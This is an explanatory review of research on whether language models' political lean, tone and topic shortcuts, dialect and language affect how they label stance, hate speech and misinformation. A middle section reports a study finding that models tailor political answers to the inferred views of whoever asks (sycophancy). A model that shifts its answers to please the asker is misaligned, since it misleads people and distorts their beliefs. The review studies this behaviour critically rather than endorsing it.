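Seven of the nine models that Yang and Menczer tested favoured left-leaning news sites, and language models usually also lean left when researchers ask them political questions. Neither result shows how well models classify what other people write, because a model can disagree with a text and still label it correctly. To find out whether a model's lean affects its labels, researchers need to measure both its own political answers and its accuracy on each side's texts.

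### Training a model on partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues deliberately gave models a political lean in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They collected six bodies of text of about the same size. Three contained left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and three contained posts from left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning parts of Reddit. They filtered out probable hate speech, then continued training a separate copy of RoBERTa, a small 2019 model, on each body of text.

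Feng and colleagues then measured each version's lean with the Political Compass Test, which gives a social and an economic score from −10 to 10. Because RoBERTa can't hold a conversation, they had it fill in the blank in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities it gave to words such as "agree" and "oppose". Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved its social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most of the other shifts were much smaller, and longer training on more text didn't push the model to the extremes. These scores didn't depend on the stance detector that Faulborn and colleagues later rejected, which Feng and colleagues used only for models that write free text.

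Finally, they fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. All five saw the same labelled examples, so only the extra text and chance could make them differ. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Extra training text | Misinformation | Hate against Black people | Hate against LGBTQ+ people | Hate against white people | Hate against men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
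| Left-leaning news | 88.6 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 87.8 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Right-leaning news | 86.5 | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The left-leaning versions were better at spotting hate against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning ones were slightly better at spotting hate against white people. Most of these differences are only one or two points, and the pattern doesn't hold for hate against men, which the version trained on right-leaning Reddit was worst at spotting. None of the partisan versions did better on misinformation than the original RoBERTa, which scored 88.8.

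When judging misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and missed more falsehoods from left-leaning ones such as CNN. The right-leaning versions did the opposite. For example, both left-leaning versions accepted a false item about Bernie Sanders and water prices in Flint, which both right-leaning versions caught. The results were reversed for a false item about Donald Trump and crime.

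Some of the results for single outlets are probably based on very few articles. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 82.35% on the *Washington Times* and 96.30% on *National Review*, which would match 14 correct answers out of 17 and 26 out of 27. With only 17 articles, changing one label would move the score by about six points.

The experiment is good evidence that partisan training text can cause partisan errors, but weaker evidence that a model's *opinions* cause them, because the extra text also exposed the model to different words, people and stories. Feng and colleagues combined the partisan versions as a remedy, which raised accuracy on misinformation to 90.9%. But combining models often raises accuracy whatever their politics, and the team compared the combination only with single models.

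### The political side or the dataset?

Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, tested models that nobody had deliberately made partisan. They used GPT-3.5 and seven open models, including Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral 7B, all of them now long out of date. Each model classified texts from three American datasets with four different prompts. The researchers sorted the texts by side:

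| Dataset | Counted as right-leaning | Counted as left-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| BASIL (news articles) | 153 labelled conservative | 170 labelled liberal |
| SemEval-2016 (tweets) | 1,342 against atheism, the reality of climate change, Hillary Clinton, feminism or legal abortion | 639 in favour of any of these except atheism |
| Elections-2016 (tweets) | 1,111 for Trump or against Clinton | 690 for Clinton or against Trump |

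Accuracy differed between the two sides in all three datasets. Neither the choice of model nor the choice of prompt made a significant difference, so the size and direction of the gap depended mainly on the dataset.

On BASIL, the models did better with left-leaning articles. For the tweets, the paper's table of scores shows most models doing better on left-leaning tweets in SemEval-2016 and on right-leaning tweets in Elections-2016, but its text describes the reverse. Either way, the favoured side differs between the two sets of tweets. If a fixed political lean were the main cause, the models should have done better on the same side in both.

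The labels are a better explanation, at least for SemEval-2016. In that set, every right-leaning tweet is labelled "against" and every left-leaning tweet is labelled "for". A classifier that found 75% of "for" tweets and 45% of "against" tweets, whatever they were about, would score 30 points higher on left-leaning tweets without having any political bias. A fairer test would compare tweets against Trump with tweets against Clinton. Elections-2016 contains both, but Ng and colleagues pooled them with the supportive tweets.

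They also tried asking the models to work out a text's political bias before deciding its stance, but this didn't remove the gap. On BASIL, it lowered the average score to 0.34, from 0.49 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

Changing only the politician's name in a sentence avoids the problem with the labels. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 political sentences and asked seven models whether each sentence was positive or negative about the politician. The answers varied with the name in every model and all six languages, and larger models had stronger and more consistent biases. Replacing the politicians' names with invented but plausible ones reduced the bias but did not remove it.

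That experiment changed the target, but Vallejo Vera and Driggers found that changing the speaker's party also shifts labels. Political names therefore affect how models label a text, but this is different from models understanding one side's arguments less well. Some of the changed labels may be reasonable, since a sentence about ending a war can praise one politician and criticise another.

### Newer models

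Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT label news articles as left, centre or right. They then subtracted the number of leftward errors from the number of rightward ones and scaled the result, so that zero means an even split and a positive number means more rightward errors. An asterisk marks a statistically significant imbalance:

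| Topic | Articles | Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 4,232 | 0.23* | 0.20* | 0.15* | 0.48* |
| Race | 421 | −0.52* | −0.49* | −0.61* | −0.09 |
| Immigration | 1,136 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.12* | 0.23* |
| LGBT issues | 282 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.21* | 0.27* |
| Abortion | 251 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.12 | 0.20 |

Three of the four models erred to the right on elections and to the left on race. An auditor who tested only one of these topics would misjudge these models' political bias.

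Part of the pattern may come from how Zhang and colleagues counted errors. Rightward errors are left or centre articles labelled "right", while leftward errors are described as "right as left or center". If this means that labelling a right-wing article "center" counts as a leftward error, a model that overuses "center" would seem to err to the left, because labelling a left-wing article "center" doesn't count as a rightward error. Gemini overused "center" more than the other models, especially on race, where its score was −0.61.

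A model's opinions are also hard to infer from these mistakes. If a model labels a centrist article "right", its opinions may be to the left of the article, or it may use the label "right" too often. Zhang and colleagues treat a model's skill at recognising right-wing language as a sign that it agrees with the right. But in the experiment by Feng and colleagues, models were better at detecting misinformation from the side they had not been trained on.

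Zhang and colleagues also measured the models' lean by having them write neutral summaries of 1,018 centrist news reports and comparing the summaries with left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same events. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen did not differ significantly in lean by this measure, but GPT's labelling errors were quite unlike those of the other two. In this case, the lean of a model's writing was a poor predictor of its labelling errors.

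#### Changing the lean with a role

A researcher can also change a model's political answers and check whether its labels change too. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) did this by assigning political roles to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models from 2025. The roles had a large effect on the models' Political Compass Test scores. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 without a role, −7.42 as a Marxist and 6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire, a range that covers most of the scale.

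The same kinds of role had much less effect on hate speech detection. Across 13,320 texts, changing the role typically moved the average probability of the answer "hate" by no more than 0.13. But this average covers hate against all ten groups in the test, so opposite changes for different groups could cancel out. For example, a left-wing role might make a model more likely to detect hate against Muslims and less likely to detect hate against men, which is the sort of effect Feng and colleagues reported.

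In a second task, the models classified debate topics as positive or negative about their subject. Compared with having no role, accuracy fell by 9.9 percentage points with left-wing roles, 11.1 with right-wing roles and 2.6 with centrist roles. Left-wing and right-wing roles both reduced accuracy more than centrist ones, but with only 30 topics, the difference between left and right is too small to be meaningful.

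These results suggest that a model's answers to political questions can change a lot without its labels changing as much. They aren't conclusive, because a model told to play a Marxist may behave differently from one that acquired left-wing views in training. A more direct test would check whether the models' compass scores correlate with how well they detect hate against each group, but Debevc and colleagues have left this for a later version of their paper.

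The compass scores may be a weak basis for that test. Gemma 3 1B scored near the political centre, but its individual answers leaned left and right about equally often, as they would if they didn't depend on the content of the questions. A researcher who read its score as a moderate position would be comparing its accuracy with a political leaning it doesn't have.

#### Politicians' posts

The benchmark by Osman and colleagues uses politicians' posts on X instead of questionnaire items. In the American part, most of the nine models in the main comparison supported more posts by Democrats and opposed more posts by Republicans. The group included GPT-5.6 Luna, which is much newer than the models in most of the other studies.

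The researchers asked about each post in seven ways, including multiple-choice questions and an invitation to write a reply, and counted a stance only when the answers were reasonably consistent. Many answers were inconsistent. Gemma 3 12B gave the same stance in its multiple-choice answers, its reply and its comment on the post for only 714 of 2,000 posts. The Israeli model DictaLM, by contrast, never opposed any political group, which looks more like a tendency to agree than a set of political views.

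The party gap could also reflect the kinds of posts in the sample. In the American posts, GPT-5.6 Luna tended to oppose partisan accusations and hostility to immigrants, and to support free speech and affordable medicines. If the 100 Republican posts contained more attacks on opponents than the 100 Democratic ones, a model that opposed such attacks regardless of party would still oppose more Republican posts.

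This benchmark could show whether a model's political lean affects its accuracy, because each model has to name the position in a post before giving its own. If people also labelled those positions, researchers could check whether models misread politicians they oppose more often than those they support.

### Fact-checks on X

For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that people on X sent to Grok and to the bot of Perplexity, an AI search company, between February and September 2025. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones.

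The people asking Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans.

The bots often disagreed. On posts that both had rated, their verdicts matched 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts:

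| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok on X and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity on X and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

The sensible benchmark is how much the fact-checkers agreed with one another, and both bots agreed with them significantly less. The versions of Grok that xAI offers to software developers did better and were statistically indistinguishable from the human fact-checkers.

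A hundred posts are too few to show whether the bots' mistakes favour one party. With 50 posts from each side, the margin of error on the difference in agreement would be about 20 percentage points.

Any such bias would matter because these bots' fact-checks can change what people believe. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, they improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when people knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions differed by party.

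### Bias, honesty or selection?

The gap between the parties may exist because the bots are harsher on Republicans, because the Republican posts contained more falsehoods, or because people submitted a different mix of posts from each side.

Users usually call on Grok because something they have just read caught their attention, so the posts they submit are not a random sample. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025 and found that 79.8% of the requests were replies in existing threads. Indicator runs a public tracker of the posts that attract the most such requests because it considers many requests a good sign of viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim.

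Selection alone can create a large gap, as in this invented example:

| Invented example | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False posts | 200 | 200 |
| False posts that users submit | 100 | 40 |
| True posts that users submit | 80 | 80 |
| Share of submitted posts that are false | 56% | 33% |

Both parties are equally honest here, but a bot that never made a mistake would still rate 56% of party A's submitted posts inaccurate, compared with 33% of party B's. This difference could arise if party A's false posts spread further, or if more of its opponents read them.

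To remove the effect of selection, researchers would themselves have to submit a random sample of posts from each party's accounts. Fact-checkers would rate the same posts without seeing who wrote them. The researchers could then compute the equal opportunity gap between the parties, separately for true and false posts. Unlike a gap in the overall share of "inaccurate" ratings, this gap wouldn't appear just because one party posted more falsehoods.

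Unequal error rates between the parties would suggest bias, but they could also arise if one party's claims were harder to check. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could show the classifier the same post under a Republican and a Democratic account and see whether it reacts to the author. They could also test its reaction to the content by writing matched claims, such as the same statement about crime under a Republican governor and under a Democratic one, and choosing cases where both are true or both are false.

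Nobody seems to have run this full comparison on Grok or Perplexity. Renault and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, professional fact-checkers and ordinary people also rated Republican posts inaccurate more often. This makes it less likely that the bots created the gap. But fact-checkers choose what to check, so their figures can have the same selection problem. Ratings from a bipartisan panel on randomly chosen posts would be more convincing.

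### Does the model guess who is asking?

The gap is a little more surprising because most of the people asking Grok were Republicans. Language models tend to produce answers that match what the user seems to want to hear (sycophancy), so one might have expected Grok's ratings of Republican posts to be lenient.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) argues that sycophancy also distorts measurements of models' political lean. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel gave political questionnaires to six models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. One part of the study used the 500 questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. For each question, they checked whether the model's answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers.

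| What the model knew about the asker | Questions on which it was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conditions differed only in an opening sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." This sentence moved GPT-5's score on the Political Compass Test from about −1.07 to 0.47, on a scale that runs here from −2 (left) to 2 (right).

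Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation is that the models assume the asker is left-leaning when the prompt doesn't describe them. They asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on 30 of the most divisive questions. With no information about the asker, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time, not far below the 87% they reached when told the asker was a progressive Democrat. When the models were asked to describe the asker, 94% of their responses mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic. Telling the models that the asker was an academic studying AI changed the main result by no more than five points.

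Parts of the argument are weaker. Models that start at 75% have more room to move right than left, which accounts for part of the difference between the two shifts. Törnberg and Schimmel also stress that the models that started furthest left moved the most to the right, but this would have to happen if the Republican sentence brought all the models to roughly the same position. The models may also have treated the sentence as a request for a conservative answer, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably played some part.

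The answers barely changed when the asker was a student, a retiree or "an ordinary American", compared with the shift for a conservative Republican. The audits therefore seem to be right that these models lean left for most people who don't mention their politics, but the audits are a poor guide to what the models would tell a declared conservative.

Törnberg and Schimmel tested only questionnaires, so it is unclear how far their criticism applies to classification. An opinion question has no correct answer, so the asker's wishes can easily influence the response. Someone who asks for a label for a clearly worded post presumably wants the correct one. The asker's wishes should therefore have little effect on labels for clear posts and more on labels for sarcastic or ambiguous ones.

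A labelling prompt hints at who wrote it, probably a researcher. If the apparent identity of the asker affects the model's labels, an accuracy gap measured by academics might not hold for a party's campaign staff, or on X, where Grok may be able to tell the asker's politics. Researchers could test this by running the same stance prompt with a Democratic asker, a Republican asker and an asker described only by an irrelevant detail, such as a favourite colour. They could then count how many labels changed, and in which direction, for left-wing and right-wing posts.

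The criticism matters more for studies that try to link a model's political lean to its accuracy. If one sentence about the asker can move a model's questionnaire score from left to right, the link may depend on which of the two scores the researcher uses. These studies should describe the asker in the same way when measuring the model's opinions and its labels.

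## Do the topic and the style of writing change the stance a model reads?

Even a classifier with no political lean and no information about the author can misread a post. Its prediction may be based on the target or the tone alone, rather than on what the text says about the target.

Judging by the target means relying on what people usually say about it. If most posts about an unpopular politician are hostile, a model can label all of them "against" and usually be right, but it will miss the supportive ones. Judging by tone means treating negative words as opposition and positive words as support. In this invented post, every emotional word is negative: "Those spineless senators have blocked the clean water bill again. Disgraceful." But the writer supports the bill, so the correct label is "for" when the bill is the target.

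### Measuring the two shortcuts

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, looked for both shortcuts in Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are long out of date. One post they discuss told Donald Trump's critics to shut up and called their attacks stupid. The model labelled the post "against" Trump and gave the insulting words as its reason.

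They used three English datasets: the SemEval-2016 tweets, P-Stance (tweets about Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders) and VAST (news comments on thousands of topics). For each label, they calculated recall, the share of texts with that label that the model found. Their bias measure, RStd, is the standard deviation of the recalls:

RStd = √[ (1/K) × Σᵢ (TPᵢ/Pᵢ − R̄)² ]

K is the number of labels, Pᵢ is the number of texts with label i, TPᵢ is the number of those texts that the model labelled correctly, and R̄ is the average recall across labels. If a model correctly labels 80% of "against" texts, 50% of "for" texts and 50% of neutral texts, RStd is 14.1 percentage points. If recall is the same for all three labels, RStd is zero.

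To study tone, they calculated RStd separately for positive, neutral and negative texts. SemEval-2016 already had tone labels, and GPT-4 supplied them for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Model | Positive texts | Neutral texts | Negative texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | Llama 2 | 22.2 | 23.7 | 7.6 |
| SemEval-2016 | GPT-3.5 | 29.4 | 25.2 | 26.8 |
| P-Stance | Llama 2 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 16.8 |
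| P-Stance | GPT-3.5 | 33.8 | 23.5 | 13.9 |
| VAST | Llama 2 | 30.2 | 5.8 | 14.6 |
| VAST | GPT-3.5 | 36.3 | 19.8 | 30.0 |

P-Stance has only two labels, so RStd is half the difference between the recalls for the two labels. Llama 2's RStd of 33.3 on positive posts therefore means that its recalls differ by about 67 points.

The paper concludes that positive and negative texts both produced larger values than neutral ones. Positive texts did so in five of the six rows, but negative texts did so in only three.

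RStd also can't show that tone caused the imbalance. Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of "against" texts and 60% of the others, whatever their tone. Its RStd is 14.1 for every tone, even though tone has no effect. Comparing the recall for one label across tones gives better evidence. Li, Zhao and colleagues did this and found that the models leaned towards "for" on positive texts and "against" on negative ones. Some of that lean may come from the difficulty of the texts, since people may also find angry support harder to recognise.

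They calculated RStd for each target in the same way. On P-Stance, GPT-3.5's two recalls differed by about 1 point for Biden, 10 for Sanders and 22 for Trump. Llama 2's differed by 5, 18 and 32. The VAST figure is less useful because they treat all the topics as one group, so it measures the overall imbalance rather than a preference about any topic.

A low RStd doesn't mean that a model is good at the task. On SemEval-2016, GPT-3.5 had its lowest value, 5.8, on atheism, but its macro-F1 there was only 27.5 because it did badly on every label. Garg and Caragea (2024), in *Stanceformer*, also found that GPT-3.5 did badly on this target. People had labelled the tweet "Remember, #God has it all worked out" as "against" atheism, but GPT-3.5 found no stance. The tweet never mentions atheism, so a reader has to infer that someone who trusts in God rejects it.

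Telling the models to avoid the shortcuts did little. Warning them that tone isn't a reliable guide to stance raised the average RStd across tones in four of six cases. Instructing them to leave out any attitude of their own towards the target lowered the average RStd across targets in five of six cases, but never by more than three points.

### Correcting the labels with a second model

Li, Zhao and colleagues then trained a small model to correct the large one's labels, a method they call calibration:

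1. The large model reads a post, a target and four worked examples, then gives a label and its reasoning.
2. RoBERTa reads the post, the target, the label and the reasoning, and gives a new label. It learns to do this from posts that people have labelled.
3. RoBERTa also trains on altered posts that GPT-3.5 wrote. Some express the same stance in different words and emotions, and others make a small change that reverses the stance.

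The reworded posts teach RoBERTa that tone can change without changing the label. The reversed ones teach it to notice small changes in meaning. The table shows each score before and after correction, with RStd averaged over tones or targets:

| Dataset | Large model | Macro-F1 | RStd by tone | RStd by target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | Llama 2 | 68.0 → 73.8 | 27.5 → 9.6 | 27.6 → 5.5 |
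| SemEval-2016 | GPT-3.5 | 73.3 → 76.2 | 18.1 → 11.3 | 13.5 → 7.7 |
| P-Stance | Llama 2 | 80.8 → 85.0 | 22.8 → 17.2 | 11.6 → 2.8 |
| P-Stance | GPT-3.5 | 80.9 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 16.0 | 6.6 → 3.4 |
| VAST | Llama 2 | 67.3 → 79.6 | 22.6 → 19.9 | 9.6 → 5.4 |
| VAST | GPT-3.5 | 70.1 → 80.0 | 16.3 → 13.3 | 8.4 → 7.0 |

(The paper gives the last starting value as both 8.4 and 18.4, but its detailed results support 8.4.)

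Every score improved, but a good deal of imbalance by tone remained. Some of the improvement comes simply from fine-tuning, since RoBERTa alone scored 82.2 on P-Stance and 73.2 on VAST, higher than GPT-3.5 without correction. The combination still did better than either model alone.

The altered posts mattered most for targets that RoBERTa hadn't seen in training. On unseen SemEval-2016 targets, correction raised GPT-3.5's score from 71.5 to 72.5. Without the altered posts, correction lowered the score to 61.4, apparently because RoBERTa had learned corrections that were right only for its training targets.

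### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated these RStd tests on current models. The closest evidence comes from the September 2026 tests by Li, Ning and colleagues, which included 2,584 examples from Chinese conversations. A model that relied on tone would often confuse "for" with "against" in these conversations, because an angry reply may be defending the target.

| Model | All errors | "For" confused with "against" |
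|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 655 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 710 | 101 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1,078 | 275 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 1,173 | 462 |

GPT-5.6 rarely made this mistake, so tone probably doesn't mislead it much in these conversations. The two Flash models made it far more often, but that may be because they misidentified who was replying to whom. Finding out would require sorting the errors by the tone of the text.

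*Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* (Nguyen and Kim, 2025) tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Adding background about the target to the prompt, from either Wikipedia or a web search, usually lowered accuracy. On tweets about COVID-19, the Wikipedia text cut GPT-4o mini's macro-F1 by 9.4 points, from 62.9.

To find out why, they asked four of the models what stance the background itself took, then counted how many tweets received that same label with and without the background. Adding the background raised the share in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and more of the changes were wrong than right. Asking the models to reason step by step and not to adopt the background's stance didn't solve the problem. Fine-tuning reduced it, but many fine-tuned models still did worse with the background than without it. A system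 that looks up a target before labelling posts about it could therefore bias its labels.

### Reading difficulty and dialect

A text's style includes more than its tone. Dubreuil and colleagues tested whether reading difficulty and dialect affect the labels of five older models: GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and FLAN-T5 Large. They measured difficulty with a standard formula:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

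On the Flesch reading-ease scale, a text with 10 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word scores about 87 (easy), and one with 25 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 38 (difficult). One study used this score to sort posts from a debating website and tweets about Trump and Biden into four bands. It then drew the same number of posts from each band and kept the share of supportive posts equal across bands.

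The largest effect was on posts about marijuana. Mistral correctly identified simply written posts against the drug about 40 percentage points less often than other "against" posts (an equal opportunity gap of about −0.4). GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5 erred in the same direction, Falcon did so less clearly, and Llama showed no clear effect.

The pattern differed on other topics. Mistral, GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5 more readily labelled difficult texts as supporting Barack Obama, while GPT-3.5 and Llama more readily labelled them as opposing gay rights. Reading difficulty made almost no difference on abortion.

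The marijuana result is based on few posts. The dataset has 626 posts on the subject, about 180 of them "against". If easy texts are as common there as in the rest of the dataset, only about 20 of the "against" posts are easy.

The dialect effects were small. The gaps, averaged over politicians and stances, ranged from 0.04 to 0.09 depending on the model, compared with 0.07 to 0.20 for reading difficulty. These averages ignore the direction of each gap, so chance alone would make them greater than zero. The 339 posts in African American English cover three politicians and two stances, or about 56 posts per combination. If a model correctly identified the stance of three-quarters of the posts in both dialects, chance would still produce an average gap of about 0.05.

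The paper's abstract puts more weight on dialect than these results justify. One of its two examples of a stereotype links African American English to opposition to Trump. But the results section reports very little dialect bias overall and describes this link as weak and present only in FLAN-T5.

The dialect detector may also have reacted to informal spelling. One tweet that it classed as African American English includes the words "guess wat he got us out of that with u only DOWN". The paper also doesn't explain how its fairness gaps account for neutral answers, which Llama gave for 61% of the dialect posts and Mistral for 22%.

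### Invented sentences or real posts?

Researchers who use invented sentences don't have to sort real posts into groups. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Pro-Woman, Anti-Man?*, built 36,000 such sentences from templates. They took 200 debate topics, each with one supporting and one opposing claim, and attributed the claims to 30 matched pairs such as "my dad" and "my mom". The label should be the same for both members of a pair.

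In a third of the sentences, the target was the people who had merely joined a discussion. For example, if a sentence says that many female truck drivers had joined a discussion about abolishing copyright, and the target is the drivers, the correct label is neutral.

Every model gave more "against" labels to the sentences about men and more "for" labels to those about women. The table shows the differences in percentage points for some of the models:

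| Model | Fine-tuned on | More "against" for men | More "for" for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | VAST | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| RoBERTa | VAST | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| BERT | SemEval-2016 | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| RoBERTa | SemEval-2016 | 10.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | – | 0.7 | 1.5 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are versions from November 2023 that had no extra training for the task, and GPT-4's differences were the smallest.

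The training data was part of the cause. Li and Zhang took each SemEval-2016 training text that contained a gendered word and inserted the opposite word, so that "he" and "she" appeared equally often. After retraining, BERT's difference in "for" labels fell from 8.5 to 0.9 points, but RoBERTa's fell only from 24.4 to 17.7.

The paper interprets the results as evidence that models assume men oppose things and women support them. But it combines two kinds of sentence, and a "for" label on the truck driver sentence would show a favourable attitude to women, not a belief that women agree with a policy. Separate figures would show how much each kind contributes. The templates also differ from real posts, in which people usually give their own opinion instead of reporting what their dad believes.

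Like other swaps, changing a word in a template sentence can show that the word affects the label, but not how often this happens with real posts. Editing real posts comes closer to ordinary use. For example, a researcher could rewrite the marijuana posts in simpler language without changing the argument, then compare the labels for the two versions.

The rewrites need to be checked, though. Li, Zhao and colleagues had three people check a sample of GPT-3.5's altered posts. Of the posts meant to keep the stance but change the wording and emotion, about 9% didn't follow the instructions. If some of those rewrites changed the stance, even a perfect classifier would change its label, inflating the flip rate.

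### Why classifiers fail on new topics

Shortcuts can work well on the topics a classifier trained on and fail on others. Words that signal a stance on abortion may not signal one on climate change, and the most common stance also varies by topic. SemEval-2016 has 464 tweets against atheism and 124 for it, but 335 that accept climate change as a real concern and 26 that reject it. A classifier that learned to answer "against" from the atheism tweets would do badly on the climate ones.

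For years, researchers mostly avoided the problem by training a separate classifier for each target, as *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) describes. The experiments by Li, Zhao and colleagues show what happened to fine-tuned models when the target was new (macro-F1 over "for" and "against"):

| Target | RoBERTa, trained on this target | RoBERTa, trained on others | Llama 2 7B, trained on this target | Llama 2 7B, trained on others |
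|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 65.4 | 26.8 | 68.7 | 46.4 |
| Abortion | 67.6 | 38.8 | 65.6 | 33.2 |
| Feminism | 68.2 | 40.4 | 71.6 | 59.5 |
| Hillary Clinton | 56.0 | 43.5 | 81.9 | 55.5 |
| Climate change | 43.1 | 18.7 | 75.6 | 58.2 |

The loss was smaller when the targets were similar. On P-Stance, where all three targets are American politicians, RoBERTa's average fell only from 82.2 to 72.0.

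A model's score on a new target can also overstate how well it detects stance. In *Stance Detection with Bidirectional Conditional Encoding* (2016), a trained model had an F1 of 0.590 on the "against" label for an unseen target, slightly below the 0.594 it would have scored by answering "against" every time.

In the Chinese test by Li, Ning and colleagues, GPT-5.6 did better than the fine-tuned models on new targets, but its score still depended on how the target was phrased. It scored 78.0 when the target was a noun phrase and 70.7 when it was a full claim. All the prompted models did worse on claims, perhaps because a claim can contain a negation or a condition that changes what counts as support.

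### Hiding the text or the target

Auditors can check for these shortcuts by removing part of the input, such as the target. If a classifier scores nearly as well without the target, it is probably labelling the text by its wording alone. Garg and Caragea tested two fine-tuned models this way on SemEval-2016. BERT's score fell only from 61.3 to 60.1, and the score of BERTweet, a similar model trained on tweets, fell from 64.2 to 62.6. They then changed both models to give the target's words more weight, which raised BERT's score to 62.4 and BERTweet's to 66.0.

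A small drop in score when the target is removed doesn't prove that a model doesn't use the target, because the subject of a tweet about Clinton, for example, is usually obvious from the tweet itself. The size of the drop also depends on the texts. In *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?* (2023), a classifier that wasn't given the original rumour still did well on replies with explicit words of denial or doubt, but on the full test set it scored significantly lower than a model that was given the rumour.

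A stricter test keeps the text the same and changes the target. For example, "They should have done this years ago", said about a smoking ban, is in favor of the target "smoking ban" and against the target "repealing the ban". A model that gives both the same label isn't using the target properly. Garg and Caragea describe an earlier dataset by Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021) that pairs texts with negated or unrelated targets for this purpose.

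Hiding the text shows how accurate a classifier could be using the target alone. In SemEval-2016, always choosing each target's most common label would be right for 56% of the tweets, and for 63% of those about atheism. A fine-tuned classifier that isn't clearly more accurate than this may not be using the text at all.

An auditor can test whether a prompted model's label depends on the target by replacing the post with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I took the bus home". The correct label is then neutral for every target, so if the model outputs "against" for one politician and "neutral" for another, the target is affecting the label. The test needs several irrelevant sentences and repeated runs. It can miss a weaker preference that affects only ambiguous posts, which an auditor could look for by pairing the same ambiguous post, such as "Well, that speech was something", with different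 politicians.

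## Are models less accurate outside English?

Most of the experiments so far used English texts. Models usually judge the same claims somewhat less accurately in other languages, and small models can do much worse. With real misinformation, it is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from the language and how much from the place a claim is about.

### The same claims in eight languages

In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) had eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters judge whether claims were true or false. The test used 1,500 parallel claims, half of them true, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. Some were the kind that fact-checkers investigate, and others were about encyclopedic facts.

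The team measured discernment with a score called AUROC. This is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

All eight models scored higher in English, by 0.046 on average. The gaps for the two smallest models were 0.116 and 0.130. Llama 3B scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, which is barely better than guessing. Mistral 7B fell from 0.834 in English to 0.646 in Portuguese, although Portuguese has plenty of digital text. Of the claims the models judged correctly in English, they got 15.7% wrong in another language.

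These figures date from September 2026, but some of the models are much older, such as DeepSeek 67B, which came out in 2023. The gap was widest in the smallest models, so it may well be smaller in the leading commercial models of late 2026, which the team didn't test. But all eight languages are major ones, and the gap could be larger in low-resource languages.

Some of these errors happen even though the model has the information it needs. Ahmad and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal numbers to predict whether a claim is true. On Arabic claims, the probe for Llama 3B scored 0.871, while the model's own answers scored 0.523.

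A probe has an unfair advantage over the model's own answers because it learns from labelled claims, so the team compared the size of the probe's lead in each language. They attribute 0.026 of the average gap between English and other languages to the models having weaker information about the truth outside English, and 0.021 to the models making poorer use of the information they have. Bad translations could explain some of the 0.026, since a garbled claim is hard for any model to judge.

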